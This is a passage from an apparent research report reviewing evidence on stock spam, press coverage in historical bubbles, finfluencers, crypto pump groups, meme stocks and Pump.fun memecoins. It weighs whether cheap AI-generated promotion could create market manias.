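The 4.29% is a poor guide to what spammers earned. The gap between the quoted buying and selling prices averaged about 13% of the share price, so a spammer who paid all of it would have lost money. (Frieder and Zittrain used closing prices because the closing quotes were not a reliable guide to actual trades.) But some spammers admitted in the fine print that a third party had paid them partly in shares, and those spammers mainly needed buyers. The emails helped them find some, and on the peak day of a campaign, trading averaged 65% above the share's usual level. If the spammer sells as the new buyers arrive, the price may hardly move, so price changes can understate how much money the emails brought in.

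An ordinary correction is unlikely to explain why the promoted shares fell. Shares that jump often fall back, and spammers might have picked shares that were already rising, so Frieder and Zittrain matched each promoted share with one on the larger NASDAQ market that had risen by about as much. The promoted shares did significantly worse afterwards. Some of their earlier rise could still have come from the spammers' own buying.

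Very few people had to respond. On the busiest day of the most heavily promoted company, China World Trade Corp, $36,842 worth of shares changed hands. If each buyer spent $100 and the spammers sent 10 million emails, about 36 people bought for every million emails sent. Both assumptions are guesses, and some of those buyers may never have seen an email.

Sending more emails brought in more trading, but with steeply diminishing returns. Frieder and Zittrain sorted the days of promotion by how many emails people had reported. The top fifth averaged 31 emails per stock and $3,439 in daily trading, while the bottom fifth averaged one email and $1,485. So 31 times as many emails went with 2.3 times as much trading, or about six times on a measure that adjusts for each stock's usual volume. Reports to a newsgroup are a crude count of emails sent, but the pattern suggests that making messages ten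 times cheaper would bring in far less than ten times the money.

### Buying despite the warning

Hu, McInish and Zeng (2009), in *The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 and stock spam emails*, used software to sort 41,135 emails by whether they disclosed that the sender had been paid and was probably selling the same shares, and about 60% did. They then grouped the companies by the kind of email that had promoted them.

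| Emails about the company | Average daily trading | Average on spam days |
|---|---|---|
| All disclosed a conflict of interest | $76,000 | $136,000 |
| None did | $69,000 | $143,000 |
| Some did and some did not | $92,000 | $295,000 |

Trading rose by 78% where all the emails had a disclosure and by 107% where none did, so the disclosure may have put off some people, but not everyone. The comparison is rough because companies with many spam days count more in the last column. Trading rose most in companies promoted by emails both with and without a disclosure, which Hu and colleagues attribute to more than one type of spammer pushing the same share. Promoters compete for buyers unless they happen to hold the same asset, in which case they help one another.

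Some buyers may have known that the email was worthless. Frieder and Zittrain point out that buying a spammed share can make sense if you expect other recipients to push the price higher. Their data cannot separate these buyers from people who believed the email. If many buyers reasoned this way, a label disclosing payment could even have attracted buyers by confirming that a campaign was under way.

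### How the wave ended

Spam filters had always kept most of these messages from being read. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) puts spam of all kinds at about 100 billion emails a day, most of which never reached a junk folder. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in around $200 million a year worldwide, or a little over $5 per million emails. Each message earned almost nothing because companies had responded to cheap sending by investing heavily in blocking spam. Spam still cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, and would have cost them much more without that investment.

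Filters alone didn't stop stock spam, because a few buyers can push up the price of a tiny stock. On 8 March 2007 the SEC suspended trading in 35 spammed companies for ten business days, in a campaign it called Operation Spamalot. Varma argues in *SEC wants to hurt stock spammers* that the real purpose was to inflict heavy losses on the spammers, not just to protect their victims. A spammer who has bought the shares and sent the emails can't sell while trading is suspended, and buyers may have lost interest by the time it resumes.

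Hu and colleagues' archive received 51 stock spam emails a day before the suspensions and fewer than eight a day afterwards. The emails that still arrived seemed to have lost their effect. Before the suspensions, promoted shares beat the market by 1.3% on the peak day of a campaign, and trading rose by 260%. Afterwards, neither effect was significant.

The suspensions probably do not explain all of the decline in stock spam. Figures the SEC (2007) released that October show that complaints about spam peaked at 221,036 in December 2006 and fell by a quarter by February, before the crackdown began. They continued falling, to 67,785 in September. Estimates of the decline in stock spam varied widely. *Has Pump-and-Dump Spam Been Dumped?* (Prince, 2007) reports that one security company saw stock spam drop from 50% of all spam in February to 5% in June. Another company measured a decline of only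 30% in the first half of the year. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that changes in their archive could explain some of their results.

Some investors still responded to stock spam. On 9 August 2007, one email company recorded its highest daily volume of spam in two years of tracking, as spammers promoted a company called Prime Time Group. Kiplinger's *Stock-Scam Crackdown* reports that the shares rose 25% that day to 11 cents, fell to 7 cents the next day after the company denied involvement, and were at 2 cents two months later. Bouraoui (2015), in *Does 'Pump and Dump' Affect Stock Markets?*, studied 110 penny stocks from February 2006 to October 2008 and found a significant rise on the first day of spam, followed by a fall. But that period includes a year before the crackdown, so the result may mostly reflect the earlier campaigns.

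Of the first 39 companies the SEC suspended, 38 were trading again by October, and promoters had switched to glossy mailers, magazine advertisements and television commercials. Promoters had also adapted to regulation in Canada, where regulators began requiring promoters of small companies to register and undergo background checks in the late 1990s. This removed most of the country's pump-and-dumps, but Kiplinger reports that many of the promoters then targeted Americans.

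The defences worked because stock spam had to pass through email providers and brokers, both of which could block it. Crypto token promoters can avoid email filters by posting on social media, and nobody can suspend a token that trades on an exchange without an operator.

### Why the smallest shares move most

On Friday 15 December 2006, investors traded 3,500 shares in Apparel Manufacturing Associates at 6 cents each, worth about $210. Over the weekend, spammers promised that the price would go to $1. On Monday, investors traded 484,568 shares and the price passed 19 cents. It reached 45 cents two days later and had fallen to 10 cents by 27 December. The SEC chose this case to illustrate a point, so it is more dramatic than most.

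When only $210 of a stock trades each day, three people buying $100 each would more than double the trading. At 36 buyers per million emails, a spammer could find them with fewer than 100,000 emails. For a large company with $1 billion of shares traded daily, adding 10% would take a million such buyers and therefore 28 billion emails, more than five years of all stock spam at the 2007 rate. If AI made each email ten times as persuasive, producing that extra demand for one day would still take about six months of all stock spam at that rate.

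Small shares also have few sellers ready to correct the price. Frieder and Zittrain calculate that someone who shorted the promoted shares and bought others could in theory have earned about 8% per campaign, but such shares are very hard to borrow. Hanke and Hauser (2008), in *On the effects of stock spam e-mails*, found that spam also affected volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices. They conclude that liquidity, meaning how easily people can trade a share without moving its price, is a major factor in how easy a share is to manipulate. Emails on several successive days work better than a single burst because they give the spammer more time to sell.

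Promotion also works better when a company is obscure, because few people buy shares they have never heard of and a single email may be the only news about a tiny company. Fang and Peress (2009), in *Media Coverage and the Cross-section of Stock Returns*, found that American shares without press coverage earned higher returns than heavily covered ones, especially among small companies and those with many individual shareholders. One explanation is that investors pay more for familiar shares, which leaves less room for later gains. If so, publicity that contains no news can still raise the price of a little-known share.

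This evidence doesn't show how large companies' shares respond to spam, because Frieder and Zittrain excluded stocks listed on the major exchanges. Spammers had promoted only ten of these in the inbox they searched. Spammers evidently thought that promoting large companies wasn't worth the effort, and the arithmetic suggests they were right.

### The press in two great bubbles

Newspapers reach the investors who buy large companies' shares, so researchers can use press coverage for a test on real bubbles. For *The Role of the Media in the Internet IPO Bubble* (2009), Bhattacharya, Galpin and colleagues read all 171,488 news items published from 1996 to 2000 about 458 newly listed internet companies and 458 comparable companies in other industries, and classified each item as good, neutral or bad news. As people remember, coverage of the internet companies was more positive than coverage of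 the others while prices rose and more negative while prices fell.

But press coverage explained very little of the boom. From January 1997 to the market's peak in March 2000, the internet shares outperformed the others by 1,646%, and Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute only 2.9% of that difference to the media. That is still about 48 percentage points, which would be a sizeable effect in a normal market. The study covers news about particular companies, so it could miss the effect of general articles about how the internet would change everything, which may have lifted all these shares together.

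Britain's railway mania of the 1840s is in some ways a better test, because most investors then could get information only from newspapers and periodicals. A broad index of railway shares doubled between mid-1843 and the summer of 1845, promoters launched more than 1,000 railway companies, and prices crashed that autumn. For *The Role of the Media in a Bubble* (2012), Campbell, Turner and Walker collected weekly prices for 591 railway shares from 1843 to 1850. They compared these prices with the tone of the *Railway Times*, the leading trade paper, and *The Economist*, which they measured by using software to count positive words. For the four years around the peak, they also read the articles and scored reports of past events separately from predictions.

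The *Railway Times* had a strong reason to exaggerate, since railway companies bought most of its advertising. Yet its optimistic predictions did not lead to higher share prices in the following weeks. The paper's tone mostly followed the market. There was some evidence that positive reports of past events raised prices, perhaps because investors were responding to real news or because reports of rising prices encouraged more buying. Companies with more coverage earned higher returns, but Campbell and colleagues attribute this to other characteristics of the companies, such as their size. More than half of the study's weekly observations had no recorded price, which makes small effects hard to detect.

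Hostile coverage did not move the market either. *The Times*, which had far more readers than the railway press, ran critical editorials for months before the crash. Railway shares rose by 0.38% on average in the weeks when its editorials dealt with railways. When the market fell, the *Railway Times* blamed *The Times* in its leading article for nine weeks in a row. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes that cheap AI-written warnings will stop a mania.

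Advertising may have mattered more than editorials. Its share of the words in the *Railway Times* rose from 15% in 1843 to 55% in 1845. The paper also grew much longer, so the advertising in an average issue went from 7,000 words to about 45,000. Most of it consisted of invitations to subscribe to new railways, with an application form and a long list of prominent local supporters. Campbell and colleagues did not test the advertising's effect on prices, but they think it may have indirectly helped the boom in new companies.

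Geisler Mesevage's thesis, *Information bubbles* (2022), is much more critical of the press. It uses a new database of railway companies to argue that fraud was more common than historians had thought, and that fraudulent companies found investors through the financial press. New journals sprang up to help sell railway shares and closed after the crash. These findings and those of Campbell and colleagues could both be right, because a newspaper can help a worthless company sell its first shares without affecting the price of shares already trading.

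If cheap advertising did increase the number of companies, it would have added to the supply of shares as well as the demand for them, and may have helped end the boom. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the market fell partly because investors realised that the many new lines would compete with existing ones and reduce their dividends.

### Advertising by ordinary companies

Listed companies also spend heavily on advertising their products, and some of the people who see those advertisements buy the shares. In *Attracting Investor Attention through Advertising* (2014), Dong Lou compared American companies' annual advertising budgets with their share prices. Companies that increased their spending attracted more small investors, and their shares earned unusually high returns that year and lower returns later. Spending also tended to rise before executives sold their own shares and to fall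 the year after. Lou concluded that some managers advertise partly to raise the share price before they sell.

Florian Focke, Stefan Ruenzi and Michael Ungeheuer studied the same question in *Advertising, Attention, and Financial Markets* (2020). They used daily records of television and newspaper advertising, and measured investors' interest by views of each company's Wikipedia page. Advertising made people look companies up, but it increased trading by too little to matter and had no short-term effect on share prices.

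The daily data make it easier to separate cause from effect. Over a year, a company with good prospects might both advertise more and see its shares rise, without either causing the other. That could explain the high returns in Lou's data, but it fits less well with the later falls and the timing of executives' sales. Both findings could also be right if advertising works slowly, by building familiarity over months, because a daily study would miss that effect.

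Neither study closely matches investment promotion, because advertisements for products such as trainers don't ask anyone to buy shares. Still, Focke and colleagues found that extra attention, which is what promoters pay for, doesn't necessarily move a large company's share price.

### Influencers and pump groups

Influencers do ask people to buy. In *Crypto-Influencers* (2024), Merkley, Pacelli and colleagues studied about 36,000 tweets about more than 1,600 tokens, posted by 180 prominent crypto influencers over the two years to December 2022. Prices rose by nearly 2% on average within a day or so of a tweet, then fell by more than 6% over the following month. The pattern was stronger for smaller tokens and for influencers who called themselves experts. Followers who bought at once and sold the next day might have made a little money, but those who took the tweet as investment advice and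 held the token for a month typically lost money.

The researchers could not randomise the tweets, so influencers may have picked tokens whose prices were already rising because of other news. It is also hard to know which influencers had been paid. But the tokens' prices rose and then fell by more, a pattern that closely resembles that of spammed shares, even though readers had chosen to follow these influencers.

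In *Finfluencers* (2023), Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues assessed the advice of more than 29,000 finfluencers (people who give investment tips on social media) on StockTwits, a social network for investors. They estimated each person's skill from how the recommended shares performed afterwards, allowing for luck.

| Type of finfluencer | Share of the total | Abnormal return per month after their tips |
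|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 28% | +2.6% |
| Unskilled | 16% | About zero |
| Worse than unskilled | 56% | −2.3% |

The worst group had more followers than the skilled group and more influence on small investors' trading. Its members tended to recommend shares that had recently risen and that other people were already excited about. Betting against their advice would have earned about 1.2% a month.

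This suggests that popularity is a bad guide to quality. Software that adjusts investment tips to win followers would probably imitate the worst group, because people like their tips. It would also recommend whatever was already going up. Many competing promoters could then promote the same few assets without agreeing to, which is a plausible route to synchronisation within an asset.

Pump groups coordinate openly on messaging apps such as Telegram. Organisers tell members when a pump will start and name the token at that moment, and members race to buy it. Tao Li, Donghwa Shin and Baolian Wang found in *Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Schemes* that the price rose by 25% on average in the first 70 seconds, while trading volume reached 148 times its usual level. The price then fell, and most of the effect had gone within an hour. Prices had often started to rise before the announcement, which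 suggests that insiders bought first and sold to other members.

Most members presumably know that the token is worthless and hope to buy and sell it faster than the others, so they don't need to be persuaded that the project is good. The organiser supplies only the token's name and a time. Better-written messages would therefore add little to a pump, though they might help recruit members.

JT Hamrick and colleagues counted nearly 5,000 pump attempts on Telegram and Discord over about six months of 2018. They found that a token's size was the best predictor of how far its price would rise. As with shares, obscure tokens rose much further than well-known ones. Organisers can run far more pumps than email campaigns, because a pump takes minutes and an email campaign took days.

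The exchange Bittrex banned pumps in November 2017. Li, Shin and Wang compared its tokens before and after the ban with tokens traded elsewhere. They conclude that pumps had lowered the prices of the affected tokens and made them harder to trade, probably because honest investors avoid tokens that strangers might pump at any moment. Frequent manipulation can therefore lower average prices, as erratic noise traders do in De Long and colleagues' model.

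### From newspapers to personal messages

The dot-com and railway studies are the best evidence that promotion plays little part in large bubbles, but they are about newspapers. Unlike a newspaper, an AI salesperson can answer an investor's doubts and offer a button to buy the share, and can do so in private, where nobody else will see the claim and object.

If the press added 48 percentage points to the return on internet shares, personal messages would need about 17 times that effect to account for half of the gap. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, shoppers were 2.7 times as likely to choose a sponsored book when using a persuasive chatbot as when using a search page. Multiplying the press effect by 2.7 gives about 130 points, or 8% of the gap. This comparison is rough because choosing a free book is very unlike investing, and the press effect may not scale proportionally. But 8% is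 far enough below half to suggest that more persuasive messages alone would not have produced the dot-com bubble.

Proportional scaling would be badly wrong if the messages pushed a story past the epidemic model's threshold, beyond which it spreads on its own. Neither study tests this, because both examine only bubbles that happened and leave out stories that nearly caught on.

In the dot-com years, changing a company's name could be very cheap marketing with a very large effect on its share price. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied companies that took names ending in ".com" or otherwise related to the internet. Their shares beat the market by about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, and the gain did not fade soon afterwards. How much of a company's business involved the internet made little difference.

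A new name cost almost nothing and gave investors hardly any information, yet it moved share prices far more than the average stock spam email or influencer's tweet. It worked because investors were already paying very high prices for anything connected with the internet, and the name identified the company as part of that group. Software that tests thousands of messages would be good at finding such labels and applying them to other companies. That could spread an existing mania to more shares at the same time, even if the software could not have started it.

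## Meme stocks and memecoins

Some recent manias grew with hardly any paid promotion. A meme stock is a listed share whose price surges because of attention in online communities, and a memecoin is a crypto token with no claim on income, whose price depends on attention. People could post about either for free well before generative AI, so these episodes help show what a mania requires besides low-cost messages.

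### GameStop in January 2021

GameStop is an American chain of video-game shops, and in 2020 many professional investors were betting that its shares would fall. Instead, the shares rose by about 2,700% between 8 and 28 January 2021, when they reached $483. By the end of the first week of February they had dropped by more than 86%, according to Fortune (2021). Many of the buyers met on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum where amateurs discuss risky trades. Reddit users had been talking about GameStop since 2019.

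The SEC (2021) published its staff's report on the episode that October. The number of accounts trading GameStop each day rose from fewer than 10,000 at the start of January to almost 900,000 late in the month, according to Fox Business' *SEC says GameStop meme stock frenzy fueled by ‘investor sentiment’*. The vast majority belonged to individuals, as FinanceFeeds' *A short squeeze wasn’t the whole story behind GameStop’s stock spike* notes, although institutions bought too. Hasso, Mueller and colleagues (2021) found from brokerage records that GameStop traders were more likely than others to have traded volatile, lottery-like shares before. Those with a taste for volatility were also more likely to sell before the peak, so less habitual gamblers were more likely to hold the shares when the price collapsed.

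SEC staff concluded that "it was the positive sentiment, not the buying-to-cover" that kept GameStop's price up for weeks. The popular explanation was a short squeeze, in which short sellers buy shares to limit their losses and so push the price up further. The staff found that such purchases were a small fraction of all buying, and that the price stayed high after their direct effect should have faded. But they could not tell why people felt positive. Some may have bought because they hoped to squeeze the short sellers, in which case hopes of a squeeze helped raise the price even if the short sellers themselves bought little.

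Staff also looked for a gamma squeeze, which works through call options, and found no evidence of one. A call gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price. A dealer who sells calls usually buys some of the shares as protection, and buys more as the price rises. Trading in GameStop options grew from $58.5 million to $2.4 billion, but most of the increase was in puts, which give the right to sell, and dealers were buying calls rather than selling them.

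Joshua Mitts and five co-authors disputed both findings in *An Academic Critique of the SEC's GameStop Report* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). The SEC staff had studied only the half of short-selling accounts with the largest positions. They had also started counting on 24 December, treating every account as if it had no short position before then. Either choice could have made them miss short covering.

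Mitts and colleagues pointed out that put options can cause buying too. Suppose a dealer sells someone a put on 100 shares. The dealer will lose money if the price falls, so it shorts, say, 60 shares as protection. If the price then rises, the put is less likely to pay out, so the dealer may need to be short only 20 shares and buys back the other 40. Mitts and colleagues found that options hedging probably made up a large part of GameStop's trading, but without the SEC's private data they could not measure how much it moved the price.

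How easily a promoter could repeat the episode depends partly on what drove the price up. If sentiment caused nearly all of the rise, almost any share might work. If short covering and hedging added a lot, the crowd needed unusually little of its own money to move the price, and a promoter would need to find a share with the same heavy short selling and busy options market. The staff's point about timing is good evidence that a squeeze wasn't the whole explanation, but their method was too crude to show that squeezes contributed little.

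Nearly 100 shares were involved in the GameStop episode, some at least as volatile as GameStop itself, according to *GameStop report makes few firm conclusions* (Nelson, 2021). Michelle Price reported that individuals were increasingly downloading trading apps at the time. So a loose crowd with no common promoter did produce some synchronisation across assets, but only among shares that the same people were discussing and could buy on the same apps.

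### What the margin calls revealed

In 2021, share trades took two days to complete. In the meantime, a clearing house, the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), guaranteed that both sides would get what they were owed. To cover that risk, it collected deposits, known as margin, from brokers. *Written Testimony of Michael C. Bodson* (2021) explains that the required deposit rises when a broker's customers make large trades in volatile shares. NSCC adds a charge if the core deposit exceeds the broker's spare capital.

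On 28 January the total requirement reached $33.5 billion, close to the record. *Hero or villain?* reports that shortly after 5am that day Robinhood, a commission-free trading app popular with first-time investors, received a special charge of $2.2 billion. Staff of the US House Financial Services Committee later found that Robinhood would have defaulted if the clearing house had not waived the largest part of its bill. The clearing house waived $9.7 billion for all brokers that day.

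Robinhood and several other brokers restricted trading in meme stocks. GameStop closed at $193.60, down 44.3% in a day, according to a memorandum for the House Financial Services Committee. The value of Robinhood customers' GameStop shares fell from a peak of $2.6 billion to $1.2 billion a day later. The fall fits the idea that the price depended on a steady supply of new buyers, though the restrictions may also have frightened existing owners into selling.

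The total margin requirement was almost as high in the pandemic crash of March 2020 as in January 2021. In 2020 it was spread fairly evenly across brokers, but in 2021 it fell mostly on those serving individuals. A mania in a few shares could therefore threaten a broker long before it threatened the whole market. Every broker paid what remained after the waivers, and SEC staff found that hedge funds broadly weren't much affected. The episode can be read as a near miss or as a sign that the system coped, but it coped by relying on a discretionary decision that the clearing house made in a few hours.

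### How opinion spreads on Reddit

*Social contagion and asset prices* (Semenova and Winkler, 2021) tries to distinguish peer influence from coincidence, since two users may both become hopeful about a share because they read the same news. Semenova and Winkler collected 1.4 million posts and 16.5 million comments from WallStreetBets and used software to classify posts as expecting a price rise, a fall or neither. They then followed users who posted about the same asset more than once and compared their changes of opinion with what their peers had written between those posts, using statistical methods designed to remove the effect of shared news.

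They found that if the odds of a user's peers being optimistic doubled, the user's own odds rose by 19%. For example, if a group went from evenly split to two-thirds optimistic, a member who had been undecided would have about a 54% chance of posting something optimistic. The estimate is imprecise because the software correctly classified only 70% of the hand-labelled posts.

This effect means that users pass on roughly a quarter of a change in opinion, measured on a logarithmic scale, at each round of discussion. If the same held for every later round, an initial push would grow by about a third in total and then stop. In the epidemic model, $R$ would be about 0.25. Talk alone would not carry opinion very far, but Semenova and Winkler also found that users became more optimistic after a price rise. A group that can raise the price by buying therefore gives opinion a second push.

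Interest in an asset looked more like an epidemic than optimism about it did. Discussion of particular shares spread faster and faster, peaked and died away. But this happened with few shares. Of the 4,650 assets that users mentioned, 90% had fewer than 31 mentions over the forum's first eight and a half years.

The data end in July 2020, before the GameStop mania. Semenova and Winkler chose this date partly because the forum attracted fewer bots and professional investors before the mania. Their results therefore describe how amateurs influenced one another, and may not apply to a forum where many participants are bots.

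### Crowding on Robinhood

An app can draw people into the same shares without giving them a reason to buy. *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used records of how many Robinhood customers owned each share between May 2018 and August 2020. Ten shares accounted for 35% of these customers' net buying, compared with 24% for individual investors generally.

Part of the reason was a list in the app called "Top Movers", which showed the 20 shares whose prices had risen or fallen most that day. Robinhood's customers bought both the big winners and the big losers, while other investors mostly preferred shares that had just gone up. A company had to be worth at least $300 million to appear on the list, so Barber and colleagues compared companies just above and just below that value. Among similar companies whose shares had moved as much, those just above it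 gained more Robinhood owners. Appearing on the list was therefore enough to attract buyers, even without a sales pitch.

Barber and colleagues then looked at herding episodes, which they defined as the 0.5% of shares with the fastest growth in Robinhood owners each day. There were nearly 5,000. Over the next 20 trading days, these shares did 4.7% worse than expected. The losses were larger after more extreme crowding:

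| Growth in Robinhood owners in one day | Episodes | Return over the following month, relative to what was expected |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | More than 20,000 | −1.8% |
| At least 750% | 45 | −19.6% |

Robinhood held only $81 billion in assets, against $3.8 trillion at the broker Charles Schwab, but its customers traded so often that they could plausibly move prices. In June 2020 they made 4.3 million trades a day, more than twice as many as Schwab's customers. Even so, the losses appeared only in companies worth less than $1 billion, much as stock spam worked on the smallest shares. Short sellers noticed the pattern and increased their bets against the crowded shares, which would have limited the overpricing.

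These results matter for optimised marketing because places on the app's list were scarce and the app's owner controlled them. A promoter might gain less from a thousand well-written posts than from one appearance on that list. The promoter could try to get onto it by moving the price of a small company's shares, though the $300 million minimum excluded the shares that are easiest to move.

### Meme stocks since GameStop

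Meme stocks have returned several times, usually on a smaller scale. In July 2025, traders bought shares in Opendoor, a company that buys and resells homes, after the hedge fund manager Eric Jackson promoted it on X. The shares rose from about 50 cents in late June to a high of over $4 on 21 July. The next day, shares in the department-store chain Kohl's briefly more than doubled before closing about 38% higher.

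The hamburger chain Wendy's had a meme-stock rally in June 2026, after its shares had lost 78% of their value in five years. *Reddit Wants to 'Save Wendy's'* (Ehsan, 2026) traces the rally to a two-word Reddit post and describes it as organic. On 24 June the shares rose 27.1% in early trading. By 9:35am, five minutes after the market opened, $368 million worth had changed hands, compared with a daily average of $68.4 million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Wendy's hits over seven-month high as retail traders spark meme-like rally* (2026).

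Very little of that money seems to have come from amateurs. Their net purchases that week were $2.2 million, equal to 0.6% of the morning's trading. This figure may leave out much of that morning's buying, and it doesn't count shares that amateurs bought and then resold. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that faster or richer traders saw the crowd forming and joined in, as the short-term traders do in Pedersen's model. Short sellers weren't the main cause. They had bet against 34% of the freely traded shares, but the data firm ORTEX said most of them were not yet under pressure to buy back.

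Wendy's shares were still at $7.74 two days later, close to Wednesday morning's $7.95 (Moadel, 2026, *Wendy's Gains 6% Amid "Save Wendy's" Meme Campaign*). But they had been at a roughly 12-year low that Monday, and a partial recovery from a low is hard to call a bubble. Wendy's had also just appointed a new chief executive and a new finance chief, which could have given investors an ordinary reason to buy.

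Keith Gill, known online as Roaring Kitty, was the best-known champion of GameStop in 2021, but he seems to have lost some of his influence. When he began posting again in May 2024 after a long silence, the shares closed 74% higher that day. On 19 November 2026, after almost two years away, he returned with a picture of a video-game cat and no text. GameStop rose just 3%, as 吳 (2026) reports in *迷因股靈魂人物回歸發文 GameStop盤中聞訊上漲3%*.

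Gill may not have caused even that, since the long-awaited game *Grand Theft Auto VI* came out the same day. GameStop had also bought a stake in eBay, which helped lift its shares by more than 30% in 2026, so their price depended less on attention than before. Investors may simply have grown used to him, as they would to any long-running advertisement. Two comebacks are too few to tell which explanation is right.

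### Tokens that cost almost nothing to launch

Meme-stock traders have to choose from existing listed companies because new ones are expensive to create, but anyone can create a memecoin within minutes for a few dollars at most on Pump.fun, a website that opened in January 2024. Its users had made over 3 million tokens by November 2024, about seven a minute, according to *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (2025). In September 2025 alone they made 655,770, about 15 a minute, according to public transaction records analysed in *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (Marino, Naviglio and colleagues, 2026).

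This is close to a direct test of the entry-cost calculation, which predicted more episodes of smaller size. All the tokens start under the same rules. Buyers pay in SOL, a cryptocurrency worth about $200 at the time, and a formula sets the price:

$$P = \frac{x^2}{k}$$

Here $k$ is a constant and $x$ is the SOL that buyers have put in, plus a notional 30 that the site adds to get trading started. Every purchase therefore raises the price. When buyers have put in 85 SOL, about $17,000, the token "graduates" to an ordinary crypto exchange. By then $x$ has gone from 30 to 115, and the price has risen almost fifteenfold.

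Only 4,338 of the tokens graduated, or one in 151. About 94% attracted less than 20 SOL ($4,000). Those that graduated took a median of 4.4 minutes from creation.

Marino and colleagues also calculated the chance of graduation at which a simple strategy breaks even. Someone who buys when the total is $x$ and sells at graduation multiplies their money by $(115/x)^2$. If they lose everything whenever a token fails to graduate, they break even when the chance of graduation is $(x/115)^2$.

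| SOL already invested | Chance that the token graduates | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 6.8% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 18.9% |
| 50 | 35.4% | 48.4% |
| 70 | 63.8% | 75.6% |

So buying and holding loses money on average at every stage shown, even before fees. This strategy is deliberately simple and ignores that real buyers can sell a failing token before it is worthless. Still, the losses suggest that most people who make money do so by selling quickly to somebody else.

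Total trading in the new tokens passed $600 million on several days in the middle of the month. But at the end of September, only about $32 million of buyers' money remained in all of them combined, an average of $49 per token. By comparison, Robinhood's customers alone had held $2.6 billion of GameStop stock. Tokens were cheap to launch, which led to a vast number of launches and heavy trading but very little lasting investment.

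The gains were concentrated. The ten most successful of the 2.6 million addresses took out about $7.2 million in the month, and the top one took out $1.9 million. Three of the ten never bought anything, so they were probably selling tokens that other addresses had bought for them, and the figures overstate their profits. But one person can use many addresses, so the real concentration might be greater. The site and the creators earn money whether or not a token succeeds. For every $1 million traded before graduation, the site collects $9,500 and the creators $3,000.

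Experience at launching tokens helped little. Marino and colleagues selected the 100 creators with the best records in the first half of September, each of whom had made at least 50 tokens. In the second half, 0.5% of their new tokens graduated, slightly below the overall rate of 0.6%. If skill at naming and presenting a token mattered much, these creators should have done better. The ten best creators may have had an advantage with tokens that had already attracted money, but there were too few such tokens to be sure.

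Automated trading didn't do much to help tokens graduate either. Marino and colleagues counted trades that bypassed the website as bot trades. Among tokens that had attracted 50 SOL, 43.6% graduated if at least three in ten trades came through the website, compared with 35.4% overall. Bots may create the appearance of activity, but they also sell quickly. A creator with $17,000 can instead graduate a token by buying it alone, which makes it look successful but doesn't bring in other buyers.

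In late 2024 Pump.fun drew criticism for livestreams in which people performed extreme acts to promote their tokens. We would expect this when the creators of so many tokens are competing for attention, since launching another token or writing another post is not enough to stand out.

### When a president does the promoting

A few posts were enough to start two of the largest memecoin manias. On 17 January 2025, three days before his inauguration, Donald Trump announced the token $TRUMP on social media. Within two days its price passed $70, which valued the 200 million tokens in circulation at about $14 billion. Companies connected with Trump kept another 800 million. By early February the price had fallen by more than two-thirds.

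The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis estimated in May 2025 that about 764,000 digital wallets had lost money on $TRUMP, while 58 had made more than $10 million each, for a total of about $1.1 billion. One person may own several wallets, and some of the losers may still have held tokens that could recover. Still, the pattern is much the same as on Pump.fun, with far more money involved.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promoted the token $LIBRA on X on 14 February 2025. Its market value passed $4 billion, then fell by more than 90% within hours, and Milei deleted the post. The data service Lookonchain traced $107 million in withdrawals to eight wallets linked to the project's team. That is more than three times the total money left in all of Pump.fun's new tokens at the end of September.

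In both cases the token was as easy to create as any other, and the posts were short and ordinary. They stood out because everyone knew the sender and people could check the account. Buyers could also expect others to see the post and react, so even someone who thought the token worthless had a reason to buy early. (Paid crypto influencers have the same advantage on a far smaller scale.) Thousands of anonymous messages cannot easily create that expectation.

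### Easy to start, or hard to imitate?

A two-word post preceded the Wendy's rally, and the Top Movers list drew in buyers without any words. These cases don't by themselves show that almost anything can start a mania, or that software producing a million posts a day would start manias constantly.

People remember the posts that worked. Most of the assets that WallStreetBets users mentioned soon dropped out of discussion, and 150 of every 151 new Pump.fun tokens failed to graduate. Almost any mania looks as if something trivial set it off, because people don't notice similar trivial things when nothing follows. The triggers were cheap, but they worked only for particular shares and audiences.

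Those audiences took a long time to form. WallStreetBets opened in 2012 and took eight years to reach a million followers. Gill and others had discussed GameStop for many months before most buyers arrived, and the two presidents had spent years becoming famous. None of this became easier when writing became cheaper. Better wording would hardly have helped either, because there was so little text.

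A promoter might reply that persuading a crowd is still affordable. Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter by chatbot costs up to about $74. At that rate, persuading the 10,000 or so accounts that traded GameStop each day in early January 2021 would cost $740,000, and persuading all 900,000 would cost $67 million, less than the $LIBRA insiders took out in a few hours. The promoter might not need to recruit the later buyers, since the rising price and the news coverage would bring them in.

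However, $74 is the price of a changed survey answer, not of a recruit who invests savings, keeps the shares when they fall and persuades friends to join. In the epidemic model, recruits raise $R$ only if they have these habits. Pump.fun tokens with more bot trading did worse, which is some evidence that bought activity is a poor substitute for such recruits. But those bots only traded, so the figures don't show what bots could achieve if they made friends on a forum, joked about their losses and argued with sceptics for a year before mentioning a share.

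Language models can do all of that cheaply, but none of these studies tested it. If other users came to trust such accounts, a promoter could manufacture some of the community that made the GameStop rally possible. Semenova and Winkler's estimate suggests that, to double the odds that an ordinary member was optimistic about a share, the fake accounts would have to raise the odds among that member's peers roughly sixteenfold, for instance from an even split to 94% in favour. A promoter could do that much more easily in a small, quiet group than in a forum with millions of members.

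Launching tokens in bulk can already produce tiny manias. Some Pump.fun creators made more than 2,000 tokens in a month, and at the average success rate about 13 of those would graduate. Each would have needed only $17,000 of other people's money. The September data provide no evidence that launching more tokens can also produce a mania like GameStop's, which depended on an existing crowd and a stock that many professionals had bet against.

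## Field evidence since AI tools reached investors and promoters

People could have promoted most meme stocks and memecoins without AI, so researchers need to compare markets with and without it to find out what it changes. ChatGPT outages during trading hours have made such comparisons possible.

### When ChatGPT went down

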